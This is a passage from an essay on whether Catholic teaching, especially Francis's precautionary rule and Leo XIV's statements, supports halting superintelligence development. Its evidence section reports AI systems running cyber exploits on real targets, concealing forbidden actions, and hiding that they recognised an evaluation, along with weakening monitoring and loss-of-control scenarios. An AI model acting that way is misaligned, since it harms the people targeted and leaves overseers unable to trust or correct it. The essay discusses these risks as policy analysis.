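Francis's rule applies only to irreversible harms, such as human extinction or the loss of control to a system able to resist every attempt to take it back. Bad advice from a chatbot and job losses don't qualify, because a company can withdraw the chatbot and a government can compensate the workers, though governments often don't. *Antiqua et Nova* had already said that a danger to humanity's survival deserves serious attention.

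Nobody can measure the behavior of a superintelligence that does not exist. But Francis asks only for information which "suggests" that damage "may" result, so evidence from existing systems can count if there is good reason to think it is relevant to later ones.

Leo XIV says in paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas* that developers have only a limited understanding of their own systems. Researchers at the leading companies largely agree. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, used to aim mainly at understanding their mechanisms fully. Over the past year it has turned towards work that can help with safety within about eighteen months. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports that a team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar move away from ambitious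 reverse-engineering.

Lindsey also reports a more worrying possibility than Leo does, that people may come to understand models less as the models improve. Overseers now rely heavily on reading a model's answers and its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so overseers may catch less this way. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute likewise warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

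However, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early findings that made networks look hopelessly tangled, and that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, paragraph 98 may soon be out of date, although knowing what each neuron responds to is still some way from knowing what the whole system will do in a new situation.

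Limited understanding is not evidence of harm. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked. To invoke the rule, an opponent of superintelligence needs information that points towards damage. Lindsey also supplies some of this, writing that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These incidents were not catastrophes, but they show that training can produce systems which act against their developers' wishes and hide it. The same conduct might be impossible to stop in a system that outperformed people at everything.

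Expert opinion adds a little to this evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate, since his employer builds such models. Still, a worry is weaker evidence than an incident, and other experts do not share it. Together, the incidents and the decline in monitoring seem enough to meet Francis's low standard of "suggests" and "may". Someone who wanted a known probability of disaster before acting would disagree, but would be asking for more than Francis does.

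### What a developer would have to show

Paragraph 98 matters more once the burden of proof has shifted, because a developer who does not understand a system can hardly show that it is safe.

Testing alone would not be enough. If a model fails disastrously once in every million tasks, a company that runs a hundred thousand tests will probably see no failures. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the model's real work. If the model recognizes a test and behaves differently, even three million tests prove little. This is already a practical problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool trained to translate a model's internal activity into readable text.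 With it, the researchers found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated and did not say so.

Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes what better evidence might look like. The Alignment Research Center, where he works, hopes to watch a model's structure form during training and use what it learns about the model's mechanism to estimate how likely the model is to fail catastrophically. Developers could make this estimate without waiting for a disaster to appear in a sample, just as an engineer can calculate the load that would break a bridge without breaking it. They would then train the model to lower the estimate. Winer presents this as a hope and lists what the center still needs to achieve it.

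Francis asks for a "conclusive" demonstration that the activity "will not" cause serious harm. A sensible reading is that the evidence must be strong enough to persuade informed people who have nothing to gain from the project, and that they must be able to check it. He can't be demanding certainty, given what he says about innovation in his next paragraph. Even a very good estimate would be a probability, so no developer of anything could meet that demand, and the rule would amount to a permanent ban.

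### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that superintelligence has a 95 percent chance of bringing a large benefit, worth 100 points, and a 5 percent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, worth minus 1,000. Carrying on without it is worth 0.

An expected-value calculation multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Here that gives 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, which is positive and so supports building. The precautionary rule supports a halt, because some information suggests serious and irreversible damage and nobody has shown that it won't happen.

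New safety evidence affects the two verdicts differently:

| What people learn | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of building | Verdict by expected value | Verdict by the precautionary rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new | 5% | 45 | Build | Halt |
| A smaller model escapes its operators | 15% | −65 | Do not build | Halt |
| Monitoring improves | 1% | 89 | Build | Keep the halt |
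| Outsiders confirm a detailed proof of safety | 0.01% | 99.9 | Build | Lift the halt, if people accept the proof as conclusive |

With these values, the expected-value verdict changes when the chance of catastrophe passes about 9 percent. The verdict under the precautionary rule changes only near the bottom of the table, and Francis gives no figure for that threshold.

The expected value depends heavily on the minus 1,000 assigned to the catastrophe, a figure nobody knows how to set. If it were minus 2,000, the first row would come to minus 5 and the result would favor not building, even though the machine was no more likely to fail. The precautionary rule isn't sensitive enough to the size of the benefit, since it would give the same answer if the benefit were a hundred times greater. In paragraph 184 Francis tells people to compare the risks and benefits of the alternatives, but he doesn't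 explain how that comparison fits with the rule in paragraph 186. He probably means the comparison for ordinary risks and the rule for the worst ones.

The calculation above also leaves out the option of building later. Suppose waiting ten years reduces the benefit by a tenth, and safety research meanwhile cuts the risk to 1 percent. Waiting is then worth 0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about 79, compared with 45 for building now. If the research achieves nothing and the risk stays at 5 percent, waiting is worth only 35.5. Someone who trusts expected value and rejects Francis's rule may therefore still favor a halt, as long as people are likely to learn how to reduce the risk during it.

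Many people would refuse the first gamble anyway. Sunstein offers a choice between losing $20 for certain and taking a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble's average loss is slightly smaller, at $19.80, yet most people prefer the certain loss, which is also why they buy insurance. This caution about large losses isn't specific to Catholics, though whether governments should share it is a separate question.

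Nobody can defend a figure of 5 percent, or of 1 percent. In a later article, *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein considers cases where people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Some writers recommend "maximin" in such cases, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, has published an argument that regulators should take this approach to AI. If the worst result of waiting is a poorer and sicker century and the worst result of building superintelligence is that nobody survives, maximin favors waiting, whatever the probabilities.

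### The risks of doing nothing

Sunstein accepts weak forms of the precautionary principle, which say only that people need not wait for certainty before acting. He considers them truisms, though useful ones. He objects to strong forms, which require regulation whenever harm is possible. He says these lead in "no direction at all", rather than in a bad one, because every option carries some risk, including inaction. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal. If the navy suspends exercises that might hurt whales, it may be less ready for war.

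In the case of superintelligence, the objection is that not building it could also be disastrous. A pandemic might kill a billion people whom a superintelligent system could have saved. If so, the precautionary principle seems to forbid waiting as well as building.

Francis's rule is less exposed to this objection than the one Sunstein attacks, because possible harm is not enough to trigger it. His rule also applies to a "project", which waiting ordinarily is not, but that is a rather weak reply because a patient who dies for want of a drug is no better off if the cause was an omission. A better reply is that humanity can still build the machine if it regrets waiting, but cannot go back to waiting if it builds the machine and loses control. People can also prepare for a pandemic in ways that do not bring the same danger, such as vaccines and narrow AI tools.

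Sunstein himself has some sympathy for this. In a chapter of *Laws of Fear* on catastrophic risk, he calls maximin "an appealing decision rule" under uncertainty and says it is particularly important for extremely bad outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, would use it only where people cannot assign reliable probabilities, face outcomes they could hardly accept, and care little about the gains they would give up. Superintelligence arguably meets the first two conditions, but it plainly fails the third if it could cure cancer. Maximin therefore supports a halt less securely than its defenders suggest, and the decision depends partly on how a halt would affect cancer patients.

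### Patients who would forgo cures

Sunstein's example of the "drug lag" is the closest parallel. A government that requires long tests before approving a medicine protects people from bad drugs, but some patients die before the good ones arrive. These deaths attract less attention than deaths from a faulty drug, because nobody can say which patients the medicine would have saved.

Francis wants to protect the most vulnerable, including the seriously ill, and the loss each of them would suffer from a halt is as irreversible as any harm could be. A defender of the halt therefore can't dismiss that loss as necessary for other people's safety.

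Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would save a million lives a year. During a ten-year halt, ten million people would die whom it would have saved. With about eight billion people alive, the halt would save as many lives as were lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by an eighth of a percentage point. If superintelligence would save twenty million lives a year, the halt would have to lower that chance by two and a half points. Ten years of safety research might well do that, but a halt would not if nobody studied the problem in the meantime.

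The patients have a claim on how people use the time during a halt. Governments that imposed one would owe them funding for the specialized tools that remained legal, and a serious effort to find out whether the larger system could be made safe. The rule would also let developers propose a modified project, perhaps a system confined to biology, and argue that it no longer threatened irreversible harm.

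### The rival who builds anyway

The halt may also fail because someone ignores it. If careful companies stop and a reckless one continues, the world still faces the danger, but without the careful companies' precautions. Experience gives this fear some support. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, published by the University of Texas, many American AI companies assured the Biden administration in 2023 that they would act with precaution. Those assurances had largely disappeared by 2025, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek announced its new model.

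A rival's recklessness does not make a company's own system safer, so the company still bears the burden of proof. Building alongside the rival can also raise the total risk. Suppose a careful company's system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has a 10 percent chance. If only the rival builds, the risk is 10 percent. If both build, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe is 14.5 percent.

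The careful company could reply that its system would arrive first and prevent the rival from finishing. The risk would then be only 5 percent, and building would look better than waiting. But a system able to stop every competitor would give its owner the kind of dominance that Leo wants people to renounce. The rival could also make the same argument for building first.

The rule in paragraph 186 has a gap. Francis has in mind a public authority that can stop a mine or a dam, but no authority can stop every AI project on earth. If a company were certain that a rival would build superintelligence unless its own safer system prevented it, the rule would require the company to halt but would not protect anyone from the rival's system. This is a strong objection to a company stopping alone, but a much weaker one to a treaty with inspections that binds the rival too.

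### A halt that evidence could lift

Francis's rule therefore supports banning superintelligence until developers show, to people able to check the evidence, that the system would not cause serious harm. Leo expressed a similar priority in October 2026, when he said he prefers reliable systems to powerful ones.

The precautionary rule cannot justify refusing superintelligence permanently. Its only ground for refusal is that superintelligence may be dangerous, and the reassessment in paragraph 187 has to consider evidence of safety as well as evidence of danger.

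An opponent might answer that no demonstration could ever be sound, since people would be judging a system more capable than themselves. If that is true, the ban would never end. But it is a prediction about what researchers can find out, and Winer's colleagues are working on the assumption that it is false. A conditional ban gives them a reason to continue because, unlike a permanent renunciation, it could be lifted if they succeed.

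## Catholic calls for a pause, a conditional ban or permanent renunciation

In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, argues that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe and the public consents. This is close to the conditional ban that Francis's precautionary rule supports. Leo XIV has not gone that far. When he spoke about AI to legislators, diplomats, reporters and scientists between August and October 2026, his clearest call for a ban was on lethal autonomous weapons.

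### What Leo has said about slowing down

The best evidence is in two sentences of *Magnifica Humanitas*. Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) quotes the better-known one, in which Leo defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" against the charge that it is hostile to progress. Leo is writing there about adopting AI and says little about developing it.

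The other sentence is broader. *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo*, by the campaign group PauseAI, quotes Leo as asking for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". The vague word "things" can easily include the training of new models, so this sentence supports a pause better than the one about adoption does. Still, Leo asks for politics that can slow things down, not for an immediate stop, and he names no system, starting date or length of time.

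Journalists have described Leo's position in stronger terms. Wysocki (2026) wrote in the Jesuit magazine *America* that Leo was talking about a pause "long before this recent pandemonium" (*What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*). Winfield, a reporter for the Associated Press, wrote that the encyclical called for a slowdown of the technology (*Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*). If a pause includes a temporary slowdown, both descriptions are fair accounts of his position on adopting AI. They somewhat overstate his position on developing it, because he has asked for the power to slow development without saying that anyone should use that power now.

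Winfield reports that by September 2026 several AI companies, including Anthropic, had called for a slowdown in development so that safety measures could catch up. Christian (2026) reports in *Experts* that two Catholic experts on AI told OSV News these calls were worth heeding.

Leo's own remarks in those months differ slightly from one another. On 21 August he told Catholic lawmakers that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely" (*To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, 2026). He wanted laws that protect users and their privacy, make technology transparent and strengthen democratic institutions. He also wanted local, national and international oversight, so that no single ideology or interest dictates the values in AI systems. He warned that poorer nations could come to depend on richer ones for AI, and called this dependence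 a possible vehicle for colonialism.

All of that is redirection. The line about not hindering innovation is awkward for anyone who wants a law against superintelligence, though perhaps less than it looks, since a city that keeps trucks out of its center is guiding traffic even if the truck drivers feel hindered. The speech doesn't seem to be a retreat from the encyclical either. According to Fortune (2026), Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter about the Pope, thinks Leo was mostly repeating the encyclical's ideas.

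On 25 September Leo spoke in Paris at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In the official text, *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (2026), he invited the delegates to see the agency as a place where humanity reflects on itself, its history and its future, and repeated Paul VI's principle that development is authentic only when it promotes every person and the whole person. *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity 'discarded'* (Arocho Esteves, 2026) reports his warning that people are casting dignity aside in the name of efficiency and productivity. *Pope Leo at UNESCO* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes his argument that AI can correlate data but cannot answer the question of what life means. Euronews' *Pope* (2026) stresses his warning that AI could become an instrument of domination and injustice.

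This complaint applies Francis's critique of the technocratic paradigm to how people judge one another. Employers could stop valuing their staff by output even if laboratories kept building stronger models. The complaint therefore supports changing those standards more directly than it supports halting AI development.

Three days later, on the flight back to Rome, a reporter asked Leo what the United States and China in particular should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks. He said he was not in panic mode and added, "I sleep at night." *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* (Mares, 2026) led with that reassurance. But he also said that the experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that people should take them seriously. President Trump had called worries about AI going rogue a hoax. Leo wanted political leaders, AI leaders and social organizations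 to meet and look at what was already happening and what might come.

This answer goes further than the encyclical, which says little about the most extreme dangers of AI. It also matters for the precautionary rule, because Leo accepted that the experts' warnings call for a response. He proposed a conversation, and in the answers that Winfield and Mares report, he neither endorsed nor rejected the slowdown the companies had asked for. An unprepared answer to reporters on a plane carries very little authority, so neither side should give it much weight.

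### Rejecting applications and rejecting capabilities

On 30 October Leo addressed scientists at a Vatican meeting organized by the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, and the Future of Life Institute. In the official Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he begins with the unease he thinks his listeners share. He says they recognize the direction to take, but people are not doing enough to move forward. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was in the audience, reproduces the five points that follow in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

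Leo's first point is that the future of AI is not predetermined, so people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject its applications". In August he had told legislators only to guide AI. "Reject" goes further, and an opponent of superintelligence might be tempted to quote it alone.

The object of the verb is "applications", though. An application is a use of a system, while a capability is something the system can do. A police force that refuses to let a program add names to a watch list has rejected an application, but the program is still able to add them. Superintelligence is a matter of capability, so a government could reject many uses of such a system without deciding against building it.

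A reader could extend Leo's sentence in two ways, though Leo draws neither conclusion himself. First, he supports the duty to reject by citing paragraph 104 of the encyclical, where he says that some systems embody wrong criteria by design, so his objection can cover a system's design as well as its use. Second, a laboratory's use of one AI model to develop a more capable successor is also an application. A government that rejected it would slow the race considerably and stay within Leo's words.

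In the same point, Leo XIV says that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. This comes closer to addressing superintelligence because it describes a kind of system, but it ranks the two without forbidding the worse one. Someone with money for only one should choose the reliable system, and most research budgets involve such choices. If developers learned to foresee and control the consequences of a superintelligent system, the comparison would no longer count against it.

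Leo is much more specific about weapons. He encourages governments to use their November meeting in Geneva for "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". His wording is gentle, but he specifies what to ban, who should act and when.

The wording differs because the two technologies differ in the decisions they necessarily make. Leo XIV says that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human oversight (the Italian word, *controllo*, can mean either checking or control). A lethal autonomous weapon makes one of those decisions by definition, so better engineering would not make it acceptable. A general AI system need not make any of them, for example when a hospital uses it to plan its laundry.

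For AI in general, Leo asks for institutions, especially international ones, that can put ethical principles into practice. He thinks people already know many of the right principles but lack such bodies, and he calls this perhaps the most urgent challenge. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) reported it as the main news of the day. The institutions would need shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about "the development and use of AI".

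Leo's wording includes "development", and a body that can challenge a decision to develop a system could presumably also stop the work. He is asking for institutions that could impose a pause, and he leaves that decision to them. Campaigners for a conditional ban need the same institutions, because somebody has to judge whether the conditions are met.

### Benanti's argument

Benanti starts from the Christian belief that human intelligence is sacred. It is capable of wisdom and moral reasoning, and it is drawn to truth and beauty. He thinks no computation has these qualities, however well it imitates them, so only human beings can be moral and legal agents. He concludes that AI must always remain a tool, because people ruled by a machine would be submitting to what he calls a "lifeless authority", one that could not answer for anything it did.

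He thinks this could go wrong if people built systems they could not control, or handed too many critical decisions to systems they could control. He calls both prospects morally unacceptable. He therefore concludes that developing superintelligence requires a "broad, verified scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "clear public consent". He also wants binding international treaties and red lines, with independent oversight to enforce them.

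The conclusion does not depend on the theology. Someone who thinks machines might one day be conscious can still want evidence that people could control them and believe the public should be consulted.

Benanti's conditions address the worry about control better than the worry about delegation. Suppose a superintelligent system had met both conditions, with scientists certifying it and voters approving it. A town council might still adopt one recommendation after another, always for good reasons, until its members no longer understood the town's affairs well enough to disagree. The system would then have become the council's master. The ban could end once its conditions were met, even though the principle from which Benanti derives it is permanent.

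The principle would rule out superintelligence for good if people would always end up obeying a system that was better than they were at everything. An opponent of superintelligence could argue that they would, but Benanti does not make that prediction. He seems to think people can resist, since he asks for a right to live free of AI and for parts of life that algorithms do not touch.

Benanti does say "never" about some narrower matters. He holds that AI systems must never make lethal decisions, whether on battlefields or in courts and hospitals, and that nobody may grant them rights. Marcus reproduces similar statements from Leo, who gives a better reason for denying them rights. Benanti says that rights should belong only to those capable of duties and moral reflection. Taken strictly, this would exclude newborn babies, although *Antiqua et Nova* states that a person's worth does not depend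 on abilities. Leo objects that legal personhood for machines would obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity", a concern about accountability that people of any religion could share.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which scientists, politicians and religious figures signed. It consists of one sentence and a short preamble. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should not lift before there is:

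- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and
- "strong public buy-in".

This is a conditional ban, because the signatories say what must happen before development may begin. It applies to development, so a company could not satisfy it by promising to use the finished system well. The preamble distinguishes superintelligence from innovative AI tools, which it says may bring unprecedented health and prosperity.

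"Not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary, but the signatories do not promise that the ban will end once both are met. Someone who privately wanted permanent renunciation could therefore sign without contradiction, and so could someone who expected scientists to reach agreement within five years. This helps explain how people who disagree about nearly everything else could sign the same statement. It also means that a signature is weaker evidence of a person's final view than it seems.

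The Statement's condition about the public goes beyond Francis's precautionary rule, which would let a developer go ahead after proving that superintelligence would cause no serious harm. The Statement would still let people refuse a system that every scientist considered safe, perhaps because they did not want a world where machines did all the important work. This leaves some room for the objections about work and human worth that a safety test cannot answer, but only if the public shares them.

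Neither condition is precise. "Broad" consensus might mean two-thirds of specialists or nearly all of them, and the Statement does not say who counts as a specialist. Public support is even harder to define. If most Americans wanted superintelligence and most Indians did not, it is unclear whether the condition would be met, though a system that escaped control would endanger people in both countries.

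Benanti repeats the two conditions with small changes that make them stricter. He requires the consensus to be "verified", and he replaces "buy-in", which a company could try to produce by advertising, with "consent". His essay does not mention the Statement or say whether he signed it, but anyone who accepts his argument could sign it.

### How campaigners use the Pope

PauseAI published its article the day after the encyclical came out. Much of it quotes Leo on the race for dominance, the remarkable pace of development and the possibility that AI will carry the moral vision of a few people. It also includes his statement that disarming AI does not mean rejecting technology, although this does less to support the group's campaign. The article also cites Cardinal Giuseppe Versaldi, who says that people should regulate these tools without demonizing them and that their makers cannot credibly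 regulate them.

PauseAI then asks readers of the article to write to their elected officials demanding a pause in AI development, and to sign a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The group does not claim that Leo supports either demand, but a hurried reader might well think he does, because the demands follow pages of papal quotation under a headline about Leo wanting to disarm AI.

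The teaching gives PauseAI some support. PauseAI objects that a handful of companies are building dangerous systems without democratic consent, and Leo likewise rejects a morality "determined by a few". To argue from this objection to a pause, PauseAI must also claim that the public would say no, or at least "not yet". It cites polls, including one in which 83 percent of Americans thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. But people who fear a catastrophe might still prefer careful development to a halt, so the figure is weaker evidence for a pause than for regulation.

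Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, chairs the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement and organized the October meeting with the Pontifical Academy for Life. He was more cautious at the meeting than PauseAI was in its use of the encyclical. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* quotes him as saying that the Vatican can help steer AI onto "a better pro-human path". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also took part, was blunter. He said the leading developers are trying to produce superhuman machines and admit there is a good chance that everyone will die if they succeed. He wants people to pursue other kinds of AI instead, ones guaranteed to remain under control.

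The academy's president described the meeting as a dialogue between different points of view, so an invitation did not imply the Vatican's endorsement. He said the participants shared the question of how to "guide" the development of AI. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* lists members of the Vatican's own commission on AI among those who attended. Their presence may matter more in the long run than anything said in public. Marcus says he agreed with many of Tegmark's recommendations for what the commission might put forward. If the commission ever proposed a conditional ban, the campaigners' idea would have a route to the Pope.

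### Whether anyone asks for "never"

The demands differ most in what would allow work on superintelligence to go ahead:

| Who | What they ask for | Kind of response | What would allow the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leo XIV, on autonomous weapons | Steps toward a ban | Refusal of one kind of weapon | He names nothing |
| Leo XIV, on AI in general | Institutions, oversight and at times slower adoption | Redirection, with room for a pause | He has not asked anyone to stop |
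| Benanti | No superintelligence without agreement and consent | Conditional ban | Verified scientific consensus and clear public consent |
| Statement on Superintelligence | A prohibition on development | Conditional ban | Broad consensus and strong public buy-in, at the earliest |
| PauseAI | A pause, and a prohibition on superintelligence | Pause and ban | Safe development under democratic control |
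| Russell | A turn to other kinds of AI | Redirection away from superhuman machines | A guarantee that people would stay in control |

The last two entries in the right-hand column are inferred from the aims that PauseAI and Russell state, since neither sets out formal conditions.

None of them calls for permanent renunciation. Among Catholic writers, the Compact essay that called for an age of resistance comes closest, but it opposes generative AI as a whole, and resisting a technology is different from promising never to build it. Hanby's doubts about modern science could lead a reader to conclude that superintelligence should never be built, but he does not draw that conclusion. No well-known Catholic author seems to have argued that people should refuse superintelligence even if it were safe and the public wanted it, though somebody may have done so in a homily or a small journal.

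Catholic teaching has reserved unconditional refusal mostly for acts it considers wrong in themselves. Fear of losing control drives most of these campaigns, but that fear does not show that building superintelligence is wrong in itself.

### Would a papal call for a halt be wasted?

Before the encyclical appeared, Matthew Sanders said in Religion News Service's *Pope Leo is focused on AI* that a pope who appealed for a halt to AI "will basically just be wasting his time". Sanders runs Longbeard, a company that builds AI products for the Church. He argued that AI will not pause, mainly because the United States and China are racing for military and economic advantage. He also thought people needed leadership from the Pope, not fear. In the same article, Brian Green, the ethicist who considers the Church mostly optimistic about technology, said that the Church should speed up its moral reflection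 without using its authority to slow development.

Sanders sells AI and would lose from a halt, but his argument deserves an answer on its merits. Recent history gives it some support. Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons in 2017, and no country that had them has given them up since. If Leo demanded a worldwide halt and everyone ignored him, governments might also find it easier to ignore his more modest request about autonomous weapons.

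A moral judgment can be right even if powerful people disregard it, so Leo would be justified in saying that a project was wrong. But that does not show that a public appeal would accomplish anything, which was Sanders's point.

A better reply is that influential people might listen. John-Clark Levin, a researcher whom Religion News Service also interviewed, said the Pope has "automatic moral credibility" with powerful policymakers in Washington and elsewhere. An appeal can also work on people who are not heads of government. A Catholic engineer can decline to join a project, and a senator can vote for a licensing law, without waiting for China to act. A call that persuaded a few dozen people in the right laboratories might delay a dangerous system by months, although Sanders counts an appeal as wasted unless AI stops everywhere.

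Events have also weakened his prediction. He made it when calls for a pause seemed to come from outsiders. About a year later, several of the companies were themselves asking for a slowdown, and Winfield reports that President Trump, who dismissed the danger, was planning to have dinner with Anthropic's chief executive. A papal appeal in September 2026 would have joined a debate that people able to act on it were already having.

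The geopolitical part of the objection still holds, since a pope has little influence over the Chinese government. But he can ask Washington and Beijing together for rules that bind both, and Leo's request for effective international institutions does part of that. The encyclical deals with present-day AI and neglects the superhuman systems likely to follow, as Levin had worried it would. Leo has not yet asked Washington or Beijing to stop building superintelligence.
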